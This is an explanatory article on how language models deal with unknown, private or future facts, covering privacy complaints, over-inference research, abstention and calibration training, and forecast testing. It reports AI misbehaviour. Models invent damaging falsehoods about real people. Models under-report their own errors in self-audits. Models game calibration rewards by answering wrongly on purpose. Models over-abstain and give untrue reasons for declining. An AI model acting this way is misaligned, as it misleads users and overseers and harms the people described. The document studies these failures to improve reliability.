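| An organisation | What salary did a certain firm offer its new accountant? | The firm or the accountant |

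People may ask a chatbot something they already know, such as their sister's name, to test what it has stored about them or because they mentioned her last week and expect it to remember. If the model doesn't have the name, it can reply, "You haven't told me your sister's name. What is it?" For facts that an organisation holds, the answer can depend on who asks. In the European Union, a person can request a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them, but a stranger can't.

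### Not knowing and not telling

A model may have no answer to give, or it may have one that it should withhold. Either can be true without the other.

| | The user may have the fact | The user should not have it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact | A name the user mentioned earlier | A hotel guest's room number, when a stranger asks the hotel's chatbot |
| The model lacks the fact | The name of the user's sister | A stranger's medical diagnosis |

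"I can't share that" is a misleading reply to the question about the sister because it implies that the model has her name. The user may conclude that the company keeps a file on their family. The same reply to a question about a stranger's diagnosis is worse, because it suggests that there is a diagnosis. The model could instead say, "I don't have any information about her health, and I wouldn't give out a private person's medical details if I did."

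The hotel's chatbot should also give the same reply whether or not the person is a guest, such as "I can't tell callers whether anyone is staying here." If it said "no such guest" about people who weren't staying there and "I can't share that" about people who were, the refusal would confirm that someone was at the hotel.

Four Canadian privacy regulators reported on their investigation of OpenAI in May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company said it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about people, even details that anyone could find online. OpenAI told the regulators that the training was 98% effective for GPT-3.5 and 100% effective for GPT-4, but the Office notes that OpenAI offered no corroboration. The figures also don't show how often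 the models had the details in the first place.

OpenAI has agreed to test a stricter rule for the children and other young relatives of public figures. Its models would refuse to give their names or dates of birth, even if a current web page listed them. A model following this rule could honestly say "I don't give out details about public figures' children", whereas "I don't know" might be dishonest because the model may have the information.

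### Why models invent personal details

OpenAI also told the regulators that ChatGPT's replies were unlikely to include details about private people, because such details rarely occur in the training data. That is a reason to expect few true details, but it does not prevent false ones, and the regulators found various examples of wrong statements about private individuals.

To show what can happen with a rare fact, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

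Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from a person's name or job. Albert Einstein's appears often enough in training text for a model to learn it, but other people's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear. A model can still learn that a date usually follows "her birthday is", so it can state a birthday without having learned the person's actual one.

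The lower bound on errors for facts seen only once builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample of text are for people whose birthdays appear there only once. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of further mentions would be for people whose birthdays are not in the sample.

A blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, or about 0.3%. An answer of just "15-06" doesn't show this. If the reader takes that answer as certain, its expected Brier score is 0.997, where 1 is the worst possible. Giving the date with its 1 in 365 chance would score 0.003. Even "some time in autumn" would be right only about a quarter of the time.

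Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess, because if it gives three different dates, at least two are wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model knows the date, since it may repeat the same wrong one.

### The noyb complaints

noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has filed two complaints about false personal details in ChatGPT's answers. The first, from April 2024, also concerns a birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of saying that it lacked the information. OpenAI refused to correct the date, saying that this wasn't possible. It could block replies to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb argues that this breaks the EU's General Data Protection Regulation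 (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate.

The second case, described in noyb's *Complaint* (2025), is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real gap between his sons. True details make an invention more dangerous, because neighbours who recognise them may believe the rest. The complaint doesn't establish whether the model had learned these details or produced them by chance.

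noyb wants the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and to order it to adjust the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. For a private citizen, a full and accurate answer would be a problem of its own, since a model that correctly described his sons would intrude further on the family. Saying "I don't have reliable information about him" would be both accurate and discreet.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles both complaints, and neither is known to have produced a decision. In late November 2026, 20 months after the Norwegian case was filed, noyb still listed it as pending, with no log entry after June 2025. The Irish regulator passed the birthday case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. That case was still pending in late 2025.

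The law is unsettled on whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen read like a news summary, so by that test it is probably personal data.

Correcting a finished model is also hard. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), on a separate complaint, reports OpenAI saying that its training data isn't indexed by person. The company can search the data for an email address, but that won't find everything about the address's owner. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't make a trained model unlearn a fact, so it blocks a person's verified details from replies. It has since developed a way to block individual details about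 public figures, which would address part of noyb's first complaint.

The Canadian investigation found that OpenAI had never tested how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals. In a later OpenAI test on publicly available facts about people, its models answered between 15.5% and 70% of questions correctly without web access. GPT-5's error rate on short biographies of notable people was much lower, at 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. These tests cover people with a public record, so they can't show how a model answers questions about someone like Holmen.

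### What models invent about their users

A chatbot that remembers its users can invent details about them too. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. One user was a software engineer in Seattle who had just been rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a coffee. The models then performed six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present for the user or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into four kinds.

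| Kind of claim | Average share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restates a given fact | 25.9% | A user who went climbing enjoys climbing |
| Takes one reasonable step | 32.5% | A user still watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl |
| Relies on a stereotype | 10.5% | A software engineer's flat is modern and functional |
| Has no basis | 31.1% | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure |

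The researchers call the last two kinds over-inference. Its share ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was over-inference.

These percentages include unsupported claims that happen to fit the fictional user, so they don't measure how often the claims were false. Several tasks also called for guesses. For "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", 57.8% of the claims in the responses were over-inference, compared with 27.0% for the birthday present. Sun and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper bound for tasks that presuppose unstated details. When they asked the models to list what they could infer, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. The judge may have applied a different standard there,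 but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the form of the request has a large effect on the results.

One task was writing letters of recommendation, and 40.4% of the claims in them had no basis. An employer would read an invented achievement as something the recommender had vouched for. A better draft would leave a placeholder for the user to fill in, such as "[example of a project you led]".

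After each task, the models also audited their own claims. Four of the twelve reported less over-inference than the judge found, one reported the same amount and seven reported more.

| Model | Over-inference, by its own audit | Over-inference, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
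| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Matching totals don't mean that an audit identified the right claims, since the models and the judge made separate lists. Sun and colleagues emphasise that models reporting less over-inference tended to commit more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06 and the correlation shrinks to about −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini.

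Audits were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. When one reply had more over-inference than that model's median and the other had less, the audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time. An audit can therefore help a developer choose which of a model's replies to check, but it is a poor way to compare models.

Invented details can also build up in a chatbot's memory. In a small pilot with two fictional users, the average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's stored profiles grew from 18.5 to 125 over eight messages. The prompt encouraged this growth with an instruction to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. But the researchers found no case of a model removing an inference because of a contradiction. For example, GPT-5.5 still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after a user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

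### From group averages to one person

A model can sometimes fairly use facts about a group to answer a question about one of its members. Suppose a user is cooking for a friend's father, who is 80, and asks whether to plan for hearing loss. A good reply is "Many people of that age have some hearing loss, so a quiet room would help." This is explicitly about the group, and the precaution it suggests does no harm if the guest hears perfectly. The model shouldn't say "He's hard of hearing," because it knows almost nothing about him.

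Adding a calibrated probability doesn't remove this difference. If 70% of 80-year-olds had some hearing loss, that figure would help someone equip a concert hall but would be little help in judging whether a particular 80-year-old dinner guest had trouble hearing.

The father also belongs to more than one group. The rate of hearing loss might be 85% among retired factory workers his age and 50% among choir singers his age. Both figures could be right, but they give different estimates for him, so the reply should name the group it relies on. Evidence about the father himself should count for more than these averages. If he chats easily on the phone, the user has less reason to plan for hearing loss.

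In the study by Sun and colleagues, stereotyped claims made up 12.7% of the total for users who fitted common expectations and 7.6% for users who defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts 500 pounds. The models had only three facts about each user, so one surprising fact may have been enough to weaken the stereotype, but many real conversations won't contain such a fact.

Inferring a trait from someone's group is especially unreliable when the trait is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a certain illness, and a habit is five times as common among them as among everyone else. Someone with the habit has only about a 5% chance of having the illness (odds of 5 to 99).

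### When a calibrated guess still wrongs someone

Suppose a user describes a colleague who has stopped drinking and keeps going to medical appointments, and asks whether she is pregnant. A model might reasonably estimate 60%. The philosopher Rima Basu, among others, argues that a belief about a person can wrong them even if the evidence supports it. This view is contested, but there are simpler objections to giving the estimate.

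A wrong guess could harm the colleague, who isn't part of the conversation. When the model decides how confident it must be before answering, it should therefore consider the possible harm to her as well as to the user.

A correct guess could also harm her if she is pregnant and has chosen not to tell her employer, because it would reveal the pregnancy. Raising the confidence threshold for answering makes this problem worse, since the guesses that pass are more likely to be correct and therefore to expose someone. Good calibration is therefore not enough to decide whether a model should answer.

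People also can't easily guard against such guesses. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 people in the US short texts from which a language model could infer a trait such as age, income or relationship status. The participants did little better than chance at spotting which trait a text revealed, and nearly half were concerned once they knew. When they rewrote the texts to hide the trait, they succeeded only 28% of the time. So someone who mentions a harmless-looking detail has not knowingly agreed to reveal what a model can infer from it.

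A model should not refuse every estimate about health or beliefs. A woman who describes her own symptoms and asks whether she might be pregnant is entitled to an estimate. A son who asks whether his father's confusion could be dementia may use the answer to get him to a doctor. The colleague's case is different because she would gain nothing from the guess. A model asked about her could reply, "I can't tell from this, and it's up to her whether to share it. If you're worried about her, you could ask how she's doing."

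### When the user supplies the fact or the model can search

Once a user says their sister is called Ruth, the model should use the name and has no reason to withhold it from that user later. If a chatbot stores such facts, it should also store where they came from. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each item as stated by the user, inferred from evidence or generated without evidence. The chatbot could then say, "You told me her name is Ruth," but check an inference before relying on it: "I've assumed you live alone because you mentioned cooking for one. Is that right?"

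A model with a search tool can find more facts about people, so it has to decide more often what to withhold. When the Canadian regulators asked GPT-4 with browsing and GPT-3.5 without it the same questions, GPT-4 disclosed more personal information. Search can also reveal something that no single page contains. For example, a school newsletter, a running club's results and a photograph of a front door might together show where a child lives.

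ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web, according to noyb's account in Dawn (2025), although noyb says the false information remains in the system. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* describes a retest in which ChatGPT mentioned business owners called Arve Holmen, with a caveat that they might not be the same person. That caution is right, because a search result for a name may be about someone else. If 20 adults, including the user's neighbour, share a name and one of them has a criminal conviction, the chance that it is the neighbour is only 5% without further evidence.

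The model should expect a search to find nothing for many private facts. If a user asks what the dentist ate for breakfast, it can say, "I don't know, and it's unlikely to be online. You'd have to ask the dentist."

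## Training models to answer each kind well

Developers teach models to abstain, hedge and forecast mainly in post-training. An ordinary set of questions and answers is not enough, because it doesn't show which questions a particular model can answer correctly. "I don't know" may be a good reply to the village question from a model that can't answer it reliably, but over-abstention from one that can.

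R-Tuning, a method from 2023, dealt with this by testing the model first. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model questions with known answers, keeps the answers to those it gets right, and changes the rest to "I don't know". The developer then trains the model on these question-answer pairs to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

These labels are crude. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of a hundred census questions, about 60 will keep their answers and 40 will get "I don't know", although the model knows them all equally well. A question it almost got right gets the same label as one it could not have answered. The labels also become outdated as training changes what the model knows. Since the new label is always the same phrase, the model can learn to link it to surface features such as obscure-sounding names, much as the word "will" revealed which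 questions were unanswerable in Aggarwal's test.

Training of this kind can therefore teach a model where the phrase usually appears without teaching it to judge its own answers. According to Terven and colleagues, R-Tuning's developers also used the trained model to score another model's answers, so R-Tuning probably taught some judgement as well.

### Three outcomes and a penalty

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed label with a score. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and a program marks each one. Training then makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the usual scheme for abstention, described by He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. By the threshold rule, the model then does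 best to answer when its chance of being right is above

λ / (1 + λ)

A method called TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold at 0.5. A user who needed a threshold of 0.9 would need a model trained with a higher penalty.

Training can also fail even when the penalty is sensible. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model may learn to abstain on everything. Early in training it solves few problems, so abstaining often scores better than trying. Once it abstains nearly every time, it tries too few problems to discover that it could improve. The threshold rule treats the model's chance of being right as fixed, but that chance grows with practice during training.

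The outcome can depend heavily on the size of the reward. In one experiment, a small neural network could solve a maze or walk to a safe square nearby. The network stopped going to the safe square when the reward there was 0.1, but always went there when the reward was 0.3 or more.

Their method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximises. For each question, it uses

(1 − *c*) log P(right) + *c* log(1 − P(wrong))

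where *c*, between 0 and 1, sets the level of caution. The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so always abstaining is no longer a comfortable place for training to stop.

This objective doesn't quite follow the threshold rule. Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *q*, and the model can choose only how often to try. If *q* is at least *c*, it should always try. Otherwise, it should try a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, that is a quarter of the time, whereas a confidence threshold of 0.8 would make it always abstain. So *c* limits the error rate on each question to 1 − *c*.

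Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of caution, using instructions such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of replies to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Even so, at most two thirds of the answers it still gave can have been right.

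### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead have the model give an answer with a stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces a method for this called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for being right. If *f* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*o* − (*f* − *o*)²

For the village figure, which has a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

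| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A model earns the highest expected reward when it honestly reports its probability *p* of being right. That expected reward is *p*², so the model also does best by giving the answer it rates most likely.

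The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 reading questions, many of which lacked a paragraph needed for the answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward.

Wu and colleagues derive the same reward by averaging the threshold rule's scores over all thresholds. Their derivation shows how to adapt the reward to different users. For example, giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic reward that penalizes confident errors more severely.

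Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how much abstaining improved its ratio of right to wrong answers across all thresholds. On hard competition problems the gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model's confidence was a better guide than GPT-5's to which answers to discard, though this doesn't mean it was better at mathematics.

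### When a model does better by being wrong

A developer who cares most about calibration might double the weight of the Brier term. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show why this is a mistake. With weight *k*, an honest model expects

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

If *k* is 2 and *p* is 0.3, the expected score is −0.12. The model can do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of zero, which scores 0. When *k* is 2, doing this raises the expected score whenever *p* is below 0.5, but when *k* is 1 or less it never does.

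The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards. Its accuracy on reading questions with some of the sources removed was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier term, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier term, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic term, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

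The largest relative losses are on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some replies gave "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the effect varied a lot between datasets. Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another, and Tan and colleagues don't know why. A logarithmic term can be safe if its weight is small enough and the developer keeps stated confidence away from 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues' version limits confidence this way.

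### Following a threshold in the prompt

When Wu et al. trained a model with the threshold stated in each prompt, its refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. They attributed this to the noise of training at many thresholds at once. He et al. reproduced the failure and trace it mainly to a standard step in the training algorithm, in which each reward, after the group's average is subtracted, is divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread.

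Suppose four of the eight replies in a group are wrong and four abstain:

| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Wrong answers, relative to the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −4.5 | −1 |

The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. The same happens in any group with only two of the three outcomes. Few groups contained all three, so the threshold had little effect on the training signal.

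RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. Without it, the severe penalties at high thresholds would dominate training, so the method gradually scales down the rewards at those thresholds. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required at the highest threshold.

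In October 2026, Terven and colleagues also left out the division, with much less success. Their 14-billion-parameter model became more careful after training, but raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the threshold. None of the training variants was reliably better than another over three runs.

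The two results may be compatible. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, so the gap between them was 1 point at every threshold *t*. When He and colleagues used this scaling throughout training, their model also failed to distinguish thresholds. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues. The later work weakens the case that one model can't serve users with different thresholds, but nobody has yet shown which of these differences mattered.

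Researchers also haven't settled whether a model should itself decide when to abstain, or should state its confidence and leave that decision to a separate rule. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on mathematics than RLCR with a cut-off. Pooling the questions from eight tests, He and colleagues found that RLCR had a higher overall score than RLEC with a 4-billion-parameter model, but a lower one with a 30-billion-parameter model. Stated confidence is more practical for a chatbot because its users rarely specify a threshold.

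### Which gains carry over

All these methods train on questions with an answer key, mostly mathematics, reading comprehension and trivia. How much they help with other questions depends on whether the model learns something general about its own limits.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Reading | Six other sets | Calibration error 0.21, against 0.46 with a right-or-wrong reward |
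| Wu and colleagues' averaged reward | Mathematics | SimpleQA | Calibration error similar to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GracefulRL | Mathematics | AbstentionBench | F1 for abstaining from 0.47 to 0.68 as caution rises |
| RLEC, 30 billion parameters | Mathematics and reading | SimpleQA Verified | Average score −0.13, where never answering scores 0 |
| Terven and colleagues' answer selector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | Average score −0.01, where never answering scores 0 |

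Calibration carries over better than the ability to decide when to answer. A model that knows few of the answers can be well calibrated by giving them all low confidence, but to score above zero it has to pick out the few it knows. The RLEC model could answer only 8% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. It still scored better than the model with ordinary training, which got −0.31, mainly because it answered less often. He and colleagues suggest that a model has fewer signs of error when it lacks a fact than when it fails to solve a problem, since failed reasoning can reveal that something is wrong.

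The AbstentionBench result is the most relevant to questions without answers, because that test includes questions that are about the future, rest on false premises or lack needed details. But the gain depended on how much caution the instruction called for. At a low level, the trained model scored below an ordinary chat model of the same size, which had an F1 of 0.59.

### Training on the future

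Developers can't grade a model's answer about the future until the outcome is known, so a question about the 2028 election can't produce a reward until November 2028. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Developers can instead use questions that resolve within weeks, or past questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, with filters to keep later information out of the model's search results. Neither option gives the model much practice at predicting events ten years away.

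The reward can be simpler than RLCR's. For a yes-or-no event, the model gives only a probability, so a Brier score is enough. The model can't gain by deliberately choosing a wrong answer, as the models in Tan and colleagues' experiments did, because it can't influence whether the event happens.

One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the replies in the model's group forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the lower squared error (0.01 against 0.09). If it doesn't, the 90% forecast has a much higher one (0.81 against 0.49). The overconfident forecast therefore scores better seven times in ten but worse on average, because the gap is larger when the event doesn't happen. The average difference would take about 84 independent questions of this kind to reach two standard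 errors.

Dividing by the standard deviation is especially harmful here. It makes every win and every loss the same size, so the forecast that wins seven times in ten comes out ahead on average, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Of two earlier studies cited by He et al., Turtel et al. removed this step so that large forecasting errors would keep their full effect, and Bereket and Leskovec found that removing it reduces overconfidence.

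### Training on events after the cutoff

To train a model on post-cutoff events, a developer needs to know which events the model has already learned about. This is difficult with real news because it soon enters the training data of newer models. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a timeline of 41 fictional events from 2030 to 2035, such as a typhoon, a football World Cup and a British general election. The researchers include checks that the details fit together.

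The main aim is to add new knowledge to a model without teaching it to make up what it doesn't know. The model first trains on invented news articles about the events in the timeline. It then trains on pairs of replies to the same question, and this training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. When the timeline contains the answer, the preferred reply gives it, and the rejected reply is outdated, made up or an unnecessary abstention. When the question is about an unknown event or an absurdly specific detail, the preferred reply abstains and the rejected one invents an answer. Pairs that teach the model to abstain are 40% of those about the timeline.

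After learning 542 facts, three small models answered between 65% and 79% of questions about them correctly. Zheng and colleagues also tested abstention with 258 questions about neighbouring events, events after 2035 and unrecorded details:

| Model | Abstained before training | After training on the timeline only | After adding general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
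| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |

Training on the timeline alone made two of the three models more likely to invent an answer, even though many of the training pairs taught them to abstain. Adding general examples of good replies helped all three, but Olmo still did worse than before training. Llama's final gain was about six questions, which could be chance.

A model should also tell the user why it lacks the answer, since a way of saying "I don't know" that suits a question about a made-up typhoon would be a poor reply to one about the November 2026 elections. Developers could teach this with pairs of examples that differ only in the date in the system prompt. If the date is 2 November 2026, the preferred reply says that nobody has won yet. If it is 9 November, that reply is the rejected one, so the model could do well only by using the date.

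### Training without an answer key

When the question is how many birds were alive in 1500 or what the dentist ate for breakfast, a marking program has no correct answer to compare with the model's. The three-outcome reward still favours abstaining, because it counts any definite answer as wrong, but it gives 0 both to a bare "I don't know" and to a reply that explains why nobody counted the birds and offers a rough range. A person or another model has to judge the reply itself if the better one is to earn a higher reward.

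Tan and colleagues don't settle how a model should express confidence on such questions. It could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near zero, and both would be honest. The simplest fix is to specify which claim the confidence refers to. For example, a model can be 99% sure that no one can recover the number of birds and 50% sure that the number was even.

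For private facts, matched questions would help keep the model from refusing by habit. In one conversation, the user could mention their sister's name and later ask for it. In another, the user could ask without having mentioned it. The judge would reward the model for giving the name in the first case and for asking for it in the second. For the hotel's chatbot, the judge would need to check that replies about guests and non-guests are the same.

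But judges make mistakes. When Terven and colleagues tested a language model as a judge of short factual answers, it agreed with the expected verdict on 44 of 56 difficult cases. They required 90% agreement, so they didn't use it. Judging whether an explanation is honest is even harder. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the trained model sometimes gave a lack of time or a technique it couldn't recall as its reason for abstaining. It was rewarded for abstaining whatever reason it gave, so training didn't check whether the reasons were true.

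### Side effects

**Over-abstention.** Grading mistakes can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. Suppose a grading program wrongly rejects a quarter of all right answers. A model that is right 80% of the time will then be rewarded as if it were right 60% of the time, and if the threshold for answering is 0.75, it will learn to abstain. This is a realistic danger with programs that look for an exact match. When Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 replies with help from ChatGPT, 40 that the program had marked wrong turned out to be right. They didn't choose the replies to be representative, so the program's overall error rate is unknown.

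A cautious model may also abstain when the answer is in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested several methods that look up facts about the invented events and add them to the prompt, and the models abstained 73% of the time. Failed lookups explain part of this, but the models also abstained when the prompt contained the relevant facts. Training should therefore include questions that the model can answer only from supplied or retrieved text, and reward it for answering them.

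**Memorised falsehoods.** Training can also make a model more likely to repeat its own mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines models that reason at length before answering. When asked to name the highest mountain, such a model might write that Everest is in Arizona, retract that claim and then correctly answer "Mount Everest". Rewarding the final answer makes the whole reply more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

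Researchers trained six open-weight models on knowledge questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers. At intervals during training, they used a multiple-choice question about each statement to measure how often the model chose the false option. That rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points after the model was rewarded for the statement, but by only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

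Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to how well it stuck, at most 0.18 points for any model. When "None of the above" was an option and the right answer, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. So the training made them less likely to reject a false statement as well as more likely to pick it.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, possibly because of the training algorithm. It divides by the standard deviation, so a right reply gets a weight of 2.6 when one reply in eight is right, but only 0.4 when seven in eight are. Lucky answers to hard questions, and any false reasoning that came before them, therefore have the most influence on training.

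These are modest changes on a multiple-choice test, and they don't show how often the models would state the falsehoods unprompted. But the models also became more likely to give the same statements in answer to the original questions, and they generally retained the memorised statements after a second round of training. A standard safeguard that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced the effect by only about half a point.

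Atmakuru and Goyal did not test rewards for abstaining. Such rewards might help by making lucky guesses rarer, but they would also reinforce any false statements in the reasoning that led to an "I don't know". Checking every sentence of the reasoning would address the cause more directly, but it would take a lot of work. Penalising statements that the model later retracts could also discourage it from testing ideas and rejecting the wrong ones, which is useful in mathematics.

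## Testing whether a model answers each kind well

A tester can check an answer about the Norfolk village against the printed census, but can't yet check a forecast of the 2028 election against the result. To test forecasts, testers can wait for the event, use past events that the model shouldn't know about, or check whether the model's forecasts agree with each other. None of these methods works for the questions about the birds or the dentist's breakfast, so the tester has to mark whether the model declines to answer and what reason it gives.

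### Waiting for events

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a model about future events and waiting for the outcomes as the gold standard, because an outcome that hasn't happened can't leak. ForecastBench and Metaculus both work this way, but the method is slow.

Waiting for answers also gives fewer independent results than there are questions. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about government policy all depend on one evenly matched election. A model that gives an honest forecast of 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A model that gives 90% to everything one party would do scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses, for an average of 0.41. If several models do this, some for each party, one that favoured the winner will top the ranking. The winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022 admitted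 to choosing answers that would maximise the chance of winning. Testing over several periods, each with different big events, makes a model less likely to stay on top by luck.

### Testing on past events

In a backtest, the model forecasts events that have already happened but that it supposedly knows nothing about. A tester can score hundreds of forecasts in a day. The risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model. This can happen through its training, its search tool or the choice of questions.

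Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has no later knowledge. Measured cutoffs often differ from stated ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It did not identify a meeting, but when the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The researchers concede that this could be a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a meeting in October. It is safer to test a model on events after its release date than on events after its stated cutoff.

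Telling a model to ignore what it learned later is an unreliable substitute. Asai and colleagues tried this with questions that depend only indirectly on a later event. GPT-4o answered 50.5% of them as someone at the earlier date should, but only 25.1% when told to think step by step, perhaps because reasoning led it to recall the later facts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to the fact that models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. It proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, dating each one and rejecting those that are too recent.

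Testers often let a model search the web but limit the results to pages from before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked this limit on about 390 forecasting questions. With the limit on, Google returned at least one page that gave a strong hint for 71% of the questions and at least one that revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

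| How the outcome got through | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone updated an old page | A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023 |
| The page linked to newer stories | A 2016 article carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023 |
| Something was missing | A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war |
| The page gave a wrong date | A page "last updated" in 2020 stated that Finland joined NATO in 2023 |

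The researchers then had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so leakage made a forecaster with almost no skill look excellent. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers had picked ones for which a search revealed the answer.

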